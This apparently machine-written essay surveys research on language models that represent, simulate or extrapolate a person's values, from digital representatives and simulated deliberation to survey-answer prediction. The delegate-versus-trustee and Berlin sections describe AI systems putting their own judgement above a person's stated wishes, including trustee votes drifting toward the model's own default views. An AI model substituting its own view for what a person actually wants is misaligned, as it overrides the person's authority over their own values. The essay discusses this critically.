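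So if Marta rejects a principle that fits her choices, she may be mistaken about why she made them. The system can show her the choices and ask again, but she decides what goes on the list. If she accepts the principle, the system should still check that she isn't just agreeing because it flatters her. She might accept "You value honesty" even if brevity explained all four choices. Her answer about the knee would help to show whether honesty or brevity was the reason.

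## Simulating what a person would think after deliberation

Marta's statements and choices show what she thinks today. It is harder to find out what she would endorse on reflection, because she can't spend a year thinking each time a model proposes something. A model could instead play her part in a discussion and report the conclusion. For that conclusion to match what she would think, the model has to respond to arguments as she would, changing its answer only when they would change hers.

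### Standing in for an absent participant

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues trained models to write what a particular person would have contributed to a group discussion. Their data came from work on the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

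The Habermas Machine starts with a small group of people who each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. A program counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winner. People then criticise the statement, and the machine revises it in the same way. The 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, though *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that only a little over 56% did. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) add that groups were less divided afterwards. People's opinions therefore moved towards a position the group could share, which may not be one that any of them would have reached alone.

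Jarrett and colleagues used a language model in place of people at the step where participants criticise the draft statement. Their data came from 1,662 discussions among 2,290 British participants. They set aside 462 participants for testing, along with all the questions those people had discussed. For each critique, the model received the question, the person's opinion on it, the draft statement, and what the person had written about other questions. The researchers trained the model to give a higher probability to the critique the person actually wrote.

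The person's writing on other questions was the most useful extra information. Adding a demographic profile to it made almost no difference, and models that had only the profile did much worse. This is a reason for a system that works with Marta to collect more of her own writing before asking about her age or income.

Jarrett and colleagues didn't want to judge a representative only by how closely it copies someone's words. Copying asks for too much, because two critiques can differ in style and have the same effect. It also asks for too little, because small differences can grow as a discussion goes on. They compared outcomes instead:

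gap = L(E[Q(ω)] with the real critiques, E[Q(ω)] with the model's critiques)

Here ω is the final group statement, Q(ω) is how much each participant would agree with it, E is the average over possible outcomes, and L measures the difference between the two results. A perfect representative has a gap of zero. The full definition takes the largest gap over a range of mediators and ways of scoring agreement, but the experiment used one mediator and one scoring model.

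The gap was small or absent when trained models replaced one participant or the whole group, but agreement fell significantly with untrained models. However, the test can hardly detect a bad representative of one person. When a model replaced a single participant, a language model judge rated the final statements about equally close to the originals, whichever model wrote the critique. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator ignores unusual critiques. A model could therefore misrepresent Marta completely and still pass the test if the mediator would have ignored her own critique anyway.

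Their examples show another way to pass. One participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model wrote only that it agreed with the draft, which "captures the nuances of the issue well". A critique this bland barely changes the outcome. The larger model did raise the participant's worry, but the worry was probably already in the opinion it was given, since the participant's real critique contains the words "as I said earlier".

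The experiment therefore tests how well a model simulates a person's first reaction to a draft when it already has their opinion on the subject. It doesn't test whether a model can predict when that person would change their mind. The agreement scores also came from a model. Jarrett and colleagues write that human endorsement is the strongest test of a representative, and they intended their representatives for simulations, not for replacing people in decisions.

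In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) put such representatives on a public website. An agent, meaning a model that acts without step-by-step instructions, interviews its user and keeps notes. It then joins discussions while the user is away and writes opinions from the notes. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Average similarity was 0.745 for opinions written from notes alone and 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is", though nearly all of them had substantial notes on their users.

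Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may already have more distinctive opinions. But longer notes didn't help either, and the agents with more notes wrote slightly more similar opinions. This is most likely because general notes about a person often don't cover the topic, so the model writes what it would have written for anyone. For instance, Marta's five items don't mention nuclear power, but a simulated Marta would still give an opinion on it.

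### A simulated deliberation beside a real one

In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after it had studied materials and heard presentations, and after a three-day discussion. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this process with six language models in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*.

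For each model, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real survey records, which they chose to match the panel in age, sex and first opinion. They gave each agent its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the respondent's opinion on the reactors. The agent answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then debated for three rounds in a group of six. In a control condition they call a sealed monologue, the same agents spoke for three rounds but saw only their own earlier turns.

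The table gives the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After reading | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
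| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The simulated citizens did not change their views as the real panel did. Reading about the issue made the real panel slightly more favourable to the reactors, but it made the simulated citizens less favourable in five of the six models. The real panel's split hardly changed during the three-day session, while the split among Qwen's simulated citizens changed by 18 points. Every model finished with a majority for halting construction, but the real panel recommended resuming it.

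The undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8% before the process to 3.3% by the end. Deliberation mostly helped people make up their minds, and they split in about the same proportions as those who had already chosen, so the percentages among decided members stayed steady. When Jang and colleagues gave the agents an undecided option, between 11% and 67% took it at the start, depending on the model. None of the six models both began and ended with roughly the panel's shares.

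The agents were better at predicting which groups were more in favour than at predicting how much support each group gave. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points at the start, the agents usually identified which group was more in favour, but their estimates of a group's support were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

It is harder to say whether the agents changed their opinions for the same reasons as people, because the survey recorded the panel's opinions and not what persuaded them. But the agents seem to have changed for reasons that would be wrong in any deliberation. The monologues ended within nine points of the debates in every model, so most of the movement didn't need anyone else's arguments. Jang and colleagues also gave each agent one argument against its position and varied only the label saying whose argument it was. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents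 switched sides when the label presented the argument as their own last turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. It would be very odd for a person to follow an anonymous argument twice as often as the same argument from an expert, even though people also trust some speakers more than others.

In earlier debates in the same study, on eight Korean policy questions, whether agents changed sides depended heavily on the prompt. Between 35% and 50% of GPT-6-sol agents changed sides over three rounds, but almost none did when Jang and colleagues added one line to the first turn reminding agents of their own survey answer. On most questions, groups also ended with nearly the same positions whether their members all started on one side, all on the other, or half on each.

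This is a serious problem for simulating Marta. If the prompt repeats that she wants the truth even when it hurts, the simulated Marta may keep that value whatever argument she meets. If the prompt leaves it out, she may drop the value without any argument against it. Neither result would show what the real Marta would do. Reading the transcript wouldn't help, because discussions in which nobody changed their mind scored at least as well for reasoning, respect and replies to others as discussions in which many people did. A better check would be to run the simulation again without the new argument. If the simulated Marta changes her mind anyway, the argument didn't cause the change.

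The models were at somewhat of a disadvantage in the comparison with the panel. Each side's summary was only about 340 Korean characters long, the agents had no experts to question, and the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. An agent given five facts about a person had far less to go on than one given that person's own account of what matters to them. The organisers also never released individual answers from the later surveys, so Jang and colleagues could compare only totals. The study is therefore good evidence that a simulated discussion can be realistic and still change opinions in unrealistic ways, but weaker evidence about how well a model could simulate someone described to it in detail.

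### Delegates and trustees

A model could also go beyond a person's present views without discussion, by working out directly what would be good for them. Political theorists distinguish between delegates, representatives who vote as their voters would, and trustees, who vote by their own judgement. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who gave up his judgement to follow their opinion would be betraying them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) tested both roles with language models and compared the trustee to Yudkowsky's proposal for acting on what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think.

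GPT-4o invented 100 Americans with varied backgrounds and wrote a biography of each. Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, then voted for them on 15 policies. Ten were contested, such as universal healthcare and stricter abortion laws. On the other five, which included vaccination and fluoride in water, experts largely agree. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be under a "yes" and under a "no", on a scale from 0 to 100, and chose the better option. In one version it made a separate estimate for each of the next six five-year periods and added them up:

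U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose a "yes" is worth 30 to someone in the first period and 60 in each later one, and a "no" is worth 50 in every period. With α at 0.5, "no" wins by 98 to 88. With α at 1, "yes" wins by 330 to 300. The same estimates can therefore produce opposite votes, depending on which α someone chooses.

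*From Delegates to Trustees* also recorded each model's default vote, which it gave when the prompt described no voter. On contested policies, the defaults were more often liberal than conservative. The paper reports that trustees who gave most weight to the long term moved towards the defaults in all four models. The share of votes matching the default rose from 63% as a delegate to 83% as a trustee for GPT-4o, and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet.

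The answers moved most on public spending and immigration. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Agreement with the models' own answer rose from about 65% to 99% on universal healthcare and from about 66% to 95% on housing for homeless people, but only from 57% to 64% on abortion. On whether to consider race and gender in hiring and admissions, the answers moved towards the model's own answer for the two OpenAI models and away from it for the two Anthropic models.

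Most of the change came from votes cast on behalf of Republicans and people earning under $50,000. Votes for Republicans matched the model's default 19% of the time under a delegate and nearly 62% under a trustee, while the match for Democrats fell from 92% to 86%. The match rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

Fulay and colleagues treat the movement on contested policies as bias, which is convincing for party but less clear for income. The trustee's answers about what is good for a Republican look a lot like the model's answers about what is good in general. But someone on a low income might be better off with free healthcare even if they would vote against it, in which case the trustee would be right about their interests. The experiment can't show whether the trustee's judgement is biased or correct, because these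 policies have no agreed answer to check against.

Trustees did better on the five policies where there was an expert consensus. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%, in line with expert opinion. But the models' defaults matched the experts on all five policies, so a trustee that followed its default would have improved by the same amount. A fairer test would use questions where the model's default is wrong and the person's biography contains the information needed to correct it.

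All the voters were invented, so nobody could check whether the delegate had predicted them correctly or whether they would have accepted the trustee's reasons. The trustee also estimated welfare rather than what a person would endorse on reflection. A person can know that something would make them better off and still not value it. For example, Marta might accept that she would be happier if she told friends fewer hard truths, but still keep telling them.

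### Attempts to compute one person's extrapolated volition

No published experiment seems to have asked a language model to work out what one real person would want after long reflection and then checked the answer with that person. The idea has been proposed, but mostly for groups. In March 2023, Leike suggested in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* that language models could be used to build towards coherent extrapolated volition, but he was writing about a society's values. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) separates the part of a person's will that others can observe from the part they have to extrapolate. Its example is someone who agrees that dogs are man's best friend and that people's friends should not be harmed, and would therefore probably agree that dogs should not be harmed. If "friend" means the same thing in both statements, the conclusion follows by logic alone,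 without any reflection.

Oleg Trott's forum post *Alignment* comes closest to a direct proposal for an individual. Trott would give a very capable language model a single goal, stated in plain words, of doing what a named person would have wanted after considering the matter carefully for a while. The post includes no experiment, but Trott argues that a more intelligent model would better understand the instruction, including that no reasonable person wanted it to starve everyone while obeying the law.

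One commenter replied that a model trained only to continue text will not simulate this deliberation. If it receives the title "Notes From a Prompt Factory", it should continue with fiction, because any such text on today's internet is fiction. A more capable model doesn't help, because it would recognise the fiction more reliably. Today's chatbots are also trained to follow instructions, which weakens the objection, but part of it still applies to Marta. There is no record of what she would conclude after a year of careful thought, so the model has to base its answer on how people write about such conclusions. Stories about personal growth tend to end with someone becoming gentler and more balanced, but Marta's reflection might make her stricter.

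Another commenter collected objections to extrapolating values. One is that a person's mood when they hear an argument may determine whether they trust it, so the same person could reflect twice and reach different conclusions. Another is that there is no standard way to make someone more intelligent or better informed, so whoever designs the procedure has to choose one. In reply, a third commenter guessed that the result would be fairly stable for a modest extrapolation, such as someone twice as clever thinking for ten times as long, even if the process never reached a final answer.

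A designer could test this guess on a small scale by simulating Marta's reflection many times, with the arguments in different orders, and looking for conclusions that recur. But agreement between the runs wouldn't be enough. Jang and colleagues' groups often reached the same position wherever they started, which suggests that the model produced the consistency. The designer should therefore run the same simulations for other people. If Marta's reflection and a stranger's both end with "I want to listen more than I speak", that conclusion probably has little to do with her.

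### Berlin's warning about the real self

Suppose a simulation predicts that Marta would, on reflection, value her daughter's security more than her daughter's freedom, and Marta says this is false. A confident designer could answer that she hasn't reflected enough yet, but then nothing she says can count against the prediction.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin described the political form of this danger in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He began with the harmless wish to be one's own master. People who want this often feel that their calmer, more rational side should control their impulses, and come to think of that side as their real self. Once the real self can want things the person does not, someone else can claim to know what it wants, and may even identify it with a church, a class or a nation. If the person resists, a ruler can blame ignorance or a lower self and say that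 coercing them sets them free.

Berlin accepted that it can sometimes be right to coerce people for their own good, but he rejected the further claim that, because it is for their own good, they have chosen it and are not being coerced. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what someone would choose if they were different as what they actually choose. A simulated deliberation works out what Marta would choose if she were better informed and had thought for longer. It becomes an impersonation in Berlin's sense when the system reports the result as what she wants now.

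In the forum discussion *on the formal definition of alignment*, one participant similarly worries that an AI following extrapolated volition might override what people currently prefer. This participant defends a framework in which the AI supplies accurate information and plans, and only the user may change the user's values. Another participant answers that even this framework lets the AI restrict people in "extremely dangerous" situations, so the AI also has to look ahead on their behalf.

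A natural reply to Berlin is that people often ask others to judge for them. Someone about to have an operation may tell the surgeon to decide what to do if something unexpected turns up. Marta might ask an old friend which of two jobs she would regret taking, because the friend remembers how she felt in her last one. These helpers go beyond what the person has said, but asking them doesn't make the person less free. If they refused to guess, they would be less useful and no more respectful.

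This is a good reply to anyone who objects to all extrapolation, but it holds only if the person asked about a particular matter and can overrule the answer. It also doesn't refute Berlin's distinction. If the surgeon decides well, the patient has reason to be grateful, but the surgeon still made the decision. Similarly, Marta can ask a model what she would think after a year of reflection without agreeing in advance that its answer is her own view.

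The power to overrule also has to work in practice. Habermolt's users could edit or withdraw anything their agents wrote, and a weekly email pointed them to something worth checking. Of 91 users whose agents had posted an opinion, only eight revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many had probably never read what their agents wrote. Low and colleagues also found that correcting an agent's notes changed its future opinions but not its existing ones. A system that builds new items on earlier ones would have the same fault unless it withdrew everything that depended on a rejected item.

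A system that simulates Marta's reflection can show her the argument that changed the simulated Marta's mind, for example that two friends stopped confiding in her after she criticised them unasked, and ask whether it changes her mind too. It shouldn't add the conclusion to her list of values and wait for her to object.

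## Predicting answers a person has not given

To simulate Marta's reflection well, a model needs an accurate picture of what she thinks now, including on subjects nobody has raised with her. A researcher can test for this with survey data by hiding some of a person's hundreds of answers and having the model predict them from the rest. This tests the model's estimate of P(g | S), but not whether it can write a good g, because the survey's designers wrote all the questions.

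### The World Values Survey test

The World Values Survey is an international study of people's social, political, economic, religious and cultural views. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned respondents' answers into plain statements, such as "I feel very secure these days". Their dataset, IndieValueCatalog, covers about 93,000 people, with an average of 242 statements each.

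They tested models on 800 of these people. A model received up to 200 of a person's statements and predicted that person's answers to 39 other questions by picking from the possible statements for each. The researchers did this three times with different hidden questions and averaged the results. They scored two versions of the task. The coarse version merges answers on the same side of a question, such as "very secure" and "quite secure", and the fine version keeps them separate.

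| How the answer was predicted | Coarse (% correct) | Fine (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o, given only demographic facts | 60.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o, given 200 statements | 63.5 | 35.6 |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0 | 48.7 |
| The answer of the most similar respondent | 69.8 | 53.5 |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7 | 59.5 |
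| A small model trained on other people's answers | 73.3 | 59.9 |

On the coarse version, GPT-4o scored 9 points above random choice with no information about the person, so it could partly predict what people in general think. Adding the person's 200 statements raised its score by another 9 points, and 50 statements were enough for about two-thirds of that gain.

But GPT-4o still predicted people's values slightly less accurately (63.5%) than a rule that ignores the person and always gives the world's most common answer (65%). The rule had an advantage, because it used real answers to the same questions from tens of thousands of people, while GPT-4o had to guess what most people would say. Even so, the rule's score is a useful baseline for judging GPT-4o's accuracy.

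The similar-respondents method, which copies the most common answer among the people who share the most statements with the person, beat the worldwide answer by almost 9 points. A person's statements therefore contain a good deal of information about their other answers, and GPT-4o's errors came mostly from failing to use it. Jiang and colleagues raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, from 54.3% to about 73% by training it on other people's answers.

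Neither of the two best methods would work on a newly generated item, such as the sentence about warning a friend once, because nobody has responded to it yet. Copying similar people requires their answers to the same question, and the trained model had also seen other people's answers to every question in the test. A designer could get around this by showing new items to other users first and checking how people with lists like Marta's responded.

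How much the statements helped also depended heavily on the subject:

| Subject | GPT-4o, told nothing (%) | GPT-4o, 200 statements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 37.2 | 72.8 |
| Migration | 32.4 | 52.7 |
| Trust in other people and institutions | 53.9 | 71.8 |
| Ethical values and norms | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| Political culture and regimes | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| Economic values | 58.3 | 58.0 |
| Happiness and well-being | 79.7 | 78.6 |

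A person's answers to religious questions are closely related. Someone who says that God is very important in their life probably believes in life after death, so predicting that belief comes close to restating what they have already said. Economic answers don't seem to be related in the same way, or at least GPT-4o couldn't find the connection. Marta's items about honesty and promises may therefore help a fair amount in predicting her other ethical views, but not her views on taxes.

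On the fine version, GPT-4o did better with a few demographic facts than with 200 statements. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this, but it is a bad sign for a system that must predict how strongly Marta holds a value as well as which side she is on. Average accuracy also hides differences between people. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B both scored 63.7% on the coarse version, but GPT-4o's accuracy varied about one and a half times as much as Llama's across demographic groups.

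### More answers, or better use of them

*ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gave models even more answers from the same survey, 232 per person, and tried to present them better. Its system first rewrites the answers as a life story. A model then predicts the next answer under three separate prompts, one about the person's beliefs and reasoning, one about their emotions and one about their habits. A final prompt asks it to weigh the three predictions.

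With the model DeepSeek-V3, this method got 50.4% of answers right for 100 people, against 43.7% when the model read all 232 answers. Random choice would get 19.4%, which is lower than in Jiang and colleagues' test because many of these questions have more options. Using only the three most relevant answers got 46.5%, also better than using all of them. Most of DeepSeek's improvement came from combining the three predictions. Replacing the story with the raw answers increased the average error only slightly, from 0.244 to 0.256, while removing the three prompts increased it to 0.321.

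Du and colleagues also varied the number of answers and found that accuracy rose quickly up to about 100 and slowly after that. They didn't compare their system with predicting the most common answer. After IndieValueCatalog, that should be the first comparison to make, because without it we can't tell how much of the 50.4% comes from knowing the individual.

Irrelevant information about a person can harm a model's predictions. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Opinions through Persona Selection* (Do, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that one irrelevant detail can change up to 30% of them. For example, if Marta mentions that she keeps bees, her predicted view on immigration shouldn't change.

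Much of the recent work uses Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered 500 questions. Researchers use it to build "digital twins", models set up to answer as a particular person would. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that reads each question whose answer is withheld, works out what a prediction might depend on, and searches the person's other answers for evidence. With GPT-5.4-nano, a small recent model, this raised the share of exactly correct answers from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) reports that summarising interviews hardly reduced accuracy in earlier research, but that in Twin-2K-500 a summary of the person led to less accurate predictions than the full transcript.

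A few well-chosen answers can be more useful than a long history if the model has been trained for the task. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 people rate which values they saw in posts on the social network X. People often disagreed. For example, everyone thought that a post saying not all disabilities are visible expressed concern for others, but they were split on whether it expressed humility. An off-the-shelf GPT model agreed with people less than they agreed with each other.

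Epstein and colleagues then trained a model on the ratings and adjusted it to each person using a small number of that person's ratings. The correlation between its predictions and a person's ratings was 66% higher than the correlation between two people's ratings. The study tested how people read values in other people's posts, so it doesn't show that the same method would find what they value themselves. But the results show that two people can use the word "humility" differently, and a system should account for this if Marta endorses an item that contains it.

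### Digital twins of Brazilian voters

Policy proposals resemble generated items more than survey questions do, because each is a concrete suggestion a person can accept or reject. In the thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (October 2026), Gudiño-Rosero asks whether a digital twin could predict which policies a citizen would support without the citizen having to read them all. The chapter on individuals first appeared in 2024, and its models are from that generation or older.

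The data came from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers saw two proposals at a time from the programmes of the main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and picked the one they preferred. 267 people made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on the choices of half the participants and had the models predict the choices of the other half. The best, LLaMA-2 7B, got 76.7% right, and the next best got 70.4%.

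The study compares these figures with the accuracy of a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always prefer Lula's proposals and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For instance, when left-wing participants chose one of Lula's proposals, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The rule makes no prediction when both proposals come from the same candidate, and in those cases the models were right between 65% and 77% of the time.

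This is good evidence that a person's politics involves more than their party, but much weaker evidence about extrapolation. The twins of the test participants had no earlier choices, only facts such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning. The proposals weren't new to the models either, since the other half of the participants had already judged them. A model could do well by learning which proposals are popular with almost everyone, and the accuracy test doesn't compare the models with a rule that picks the more popular proposal.

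A test for Marta would instead have to give the model her own past choices and then ask about proposals that neither she nor anyone else in the training data had seen. Fish and colleagues came closer to this when they used each person's own answers to predict that person's ratings of statements about abortion.

### How far a model gets without knowing the person

People don't always agree with themselves. If Marta answers the same question differently a month later, no model can match both answers. Researchers therefore often divide a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains:

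normalised accuracy = (share of answers the model gets right) / (share the person repeats when asked again)

A score of 1 means the model predicts the person as well as the person's own earlier answers do. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites scores of 86% for models given interviews and surveys, and 87.7% for the original Twin-2K-500 twins, whose unadjusted accuracy was 71.7%.

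*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) shows why these scores should be interpreted carefully. The researchers wrote 28 stories of complete lives, covering work, family, friendships, hobbies and death, and varied details such as income and age at death. They showed pairs of stories to about 3,000 Americans and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Some people saw the same pair again four weeks later. GPT-5.4 made the same choices when told only that the person was an adult living in the United States.

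The table shows how well different predictors match a person's choice. Each story in a pair was about equally likely to be chosen, so a correlation of r means the predictor matches the person's choice (1 + r)/2 of the time. Rows marked with an asterisk are ceilings calculated from the study's estimates of how often people answer at random and how much their real preferences differ.

| Predictor of a person's choice | Correlation | Agreement |
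|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| What most people really prefer* | 0.41 | 71% |
| The person's own choice, four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |
| What the person really prefers* | 0.70 | 85% |

GPT-5.4 was better than another person's choice at predicting which of two stories a person would choose. Abdel Haq and colleagues warn against concluding that the model knows us better than we know ourselves. Another person is a poor guide because they have their own tastes and, by the study's estimate, answer at random about 30% of the time. GPT-5.4 is much more consistent and usually picks the story most people prefer, in an estimated 86% to 92% of pairs.

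Dividing 68% by 74% gives a normalised accuracy of about 91%, which is higher than either figure for the twins, even though GPT-5.4 knew nothing about the individual. The tasks are different, so GPT-5.4 wouldn't necessarily beat a twin on the twin's own questions. But a normalised accuracy near 90% isn't enough by itself to show that a model has learned anything about a particular person.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality tests. Models predicted people's scores from their writing with low average error, but many of the predictions were close to what the model would predict for anyone. Most people are near the average on most traits, so predicting the average usually produces a small error, but the error is large for people at either end, who are the ones a personal prediction ought to help.

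According to the life-story table, perfect knowledge of public opinion would match 71% of choices, and perfect knowledge of the person would match 85%. Better models can improve from 68% to 71% without learning anything about Marta, but they need information about her to go above 71%.

Abdel Haq and colleagues tried to provide that information by giving GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then adding the person's answers to eight questions about their attitudes. One question asked how well the sentence "Living a long life is very important to me" described them, and others covered money, work, hardship, risk and generosity. These are very like Marta's stated items. The correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered directly, but fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first. The researchers conclude that the information made no meaningful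 difference.

GPT-5.4's choices changed more when it was given the attitudes than they would have if the researchers had just asked again, so it did use them. But the changes didn't bring its choices much closer to the person's. One likely reason is that the stories involve many things the eight questions leave out, such as friendships and family. Another is that, as with Marta's list, high scores for long life and financial comfort don't show how much of one someone would give up for the other.

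In the one-hour interview study described earlier, a model given a lot of information about each person also predicted answers no better than guessing the majority's answer. Personal information therefore didn't help predict choices between values in two studies, though it clearly helped in the survey studies. The likely reason, as with GATE's better results, is that a survey's hidden answers are often about the same subjects as the visible ones.

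### Values inferred from a month of chat

Marta wrote her five items deliberately. Many people never make such a list, but they do talk to chatbots, and a model could try to work out their values from those conversations. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat for about a month with "Day", a chatbot that acted as a friend and had no instructions to ask about values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages each, on topics such as rodeos, job stress and cheap food.

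They also filled in a standard questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. It has 57 descriptions of people, three for each of 19 values, and respondents rate how similar they are to each person described, from 1 to 6. A model then filled in the same questionnaire on each respondent's behalf, using only the chats.

The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.58. The model gave the same answer as the participant 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. It tended to overestimate self-direction, which covers freedom of thought and action, and to underestimate tradition.

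The correlation is hard to interpret because Yun and colleagues give one overall figure, not one for each person. Most people rate caring for friends and family above having power over others, so a profile of a typical person in their twenties would probably correlate with these questionnaires too, but the researchers didn't make that comparison.

Their figures for single values suggest it would have mattered. On freedom to develop one's own ideas, the model came within one point 75% of the time, one of its better results. But its agreement score was only 0.01, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nearly everyone in the group probably rated this value highly, and the model did too, without distinguishing between participants. It scored best on humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41), where it picked up some real differences.

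Another part of the study comes closer to extrapolation, because the model wrote new text and the person judged it. Participants read four answers to each of five questions, without knowing where the answers came from, and rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer was like them. Two questions were about wealth and community, and participants wrote the other three themselves, such as "What does love mean to you?"

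| What the model worked from | Wealth | Community | Own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's 19 questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Values opposite to the person's | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Answers based on random values still scored around 3.5, and participants described some of them as nice and general enough to fit anyone. Answers based on the person's own material scored at least 0.9 points higher, so their ratings did not come from agreeable prose alone. The ratings reflect both content and style, and the version based on chats could copy the person's way of writing. But the version based on 19 numbers couldn't, and it did almost as well. The study had only 20 participants, but it is encouraging evidence that a model can use a short record of someone's values to write new statements they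 recognise as theirs.

Participants also compared two charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire and one from the model, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 preferred their own. Of the five who preferred the model's, one had misread some questions, and another said that Koreans tend to pick middle answers and that the model's were bolder. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values, though this is weak evidence because the model's explanations are so fluent. The participants were all in their twenties and came through the researchers' own contacts, so older or less talkative people might have produced quite different results.

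### Errors from silence

Some of the model's worst mistakes were about subjects that had never come up. One participant rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model rated it 2, on the grounds that he never talked about it. Another participant rated nature 6, and the model rated it 2. He had talked about meditation, which he thought was an obvious clue.

Silence about a topic is usually weak evidence of indifference, because much of what people care about never comes up in casual conversation. As an invented example, suppose that half of people care about national security, and that 80% of those who care and 95% of those who don't never mention it in a month of casual chat. A month of silence then multiplies the odds that someone cares by 0.80/0.95, so the probability falls only from 50% to 46%. Predicting a score of 2 out of 6 because of that silence gives it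 too much weight.

A person's silence on a subject is stronger evidence when the subject had many chances to come up. If Marta spends a month describing her friends' problems and never mentions telling them what she thinks, that is some evidence of how she treats friends. The model would have to consider what the conversation was about before concluding anything from an omission. One participant made the same point about Day, saying that if she kept talking about her job, its impression of her would come from her job, which is only part of her life.

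The model also sometimes read too much into what people said. It inferred from one participant's cheap kebab that he didn't care about wealth. It rated another participant 6 out of 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed because she had said she was embarrassed to exist, but she rated herself 3 and said she didn't really care what other people thought of her.

The model sometimes predicted answers well from indirect evidence. It connected another participant's strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school, and predicted 5 out of 6 for national security, which matched his own answer. He was impressed that it had inferred this from things he thought were unrelated. A rule against all inference from indirect evidence would have prevented this correct prediction.

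When a model draws a wrong conclusion from what a person hasn't mentioned, the error is especially hard to correct because the person may accept it. The participant who had given national security a 5 read the model's explanation and said that it was "really true" and that he just didn't think about it. He may have learned something about himself, but anyone who has always lived in a stable country would probably think little about its stability, and he might value it a great deal if he lost it.

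A system can avoid most of this by recording "no evidence" separately from "not important". Marta's list doesn't mention nature, money or her country. For predicting her view on one of them, the most common answer among people like her is a better starting point than a low score, but asking her is better than either.

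## When the model's own values enter the text

Marta's list doesn't mention money, but a model asked for a value item about money will write one anyway. Some of that item has to come from the model. If her stated items S contain no information about a new item g, then P(g | S) equals P(g), the model's estimate before it read her list.

How much the model adds depends on how closely her items bear on the new one. In an example with invented numbers, a model starts out 80% sure that any given person would leave a friend's bad decision alone, which is odds of 4 to 1, but Marta is someone who keeps arguing. If one of her items is ten times as likely to come from a person who keeps arguing, the odds fall to 4 to 10 and the estimate to 29%. If her closest item is only twice as likely to, the estimate falls to 67%. If nothing on her list is relevant, it stays at 80%. The model would therefore get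 Marta right only in the first case.

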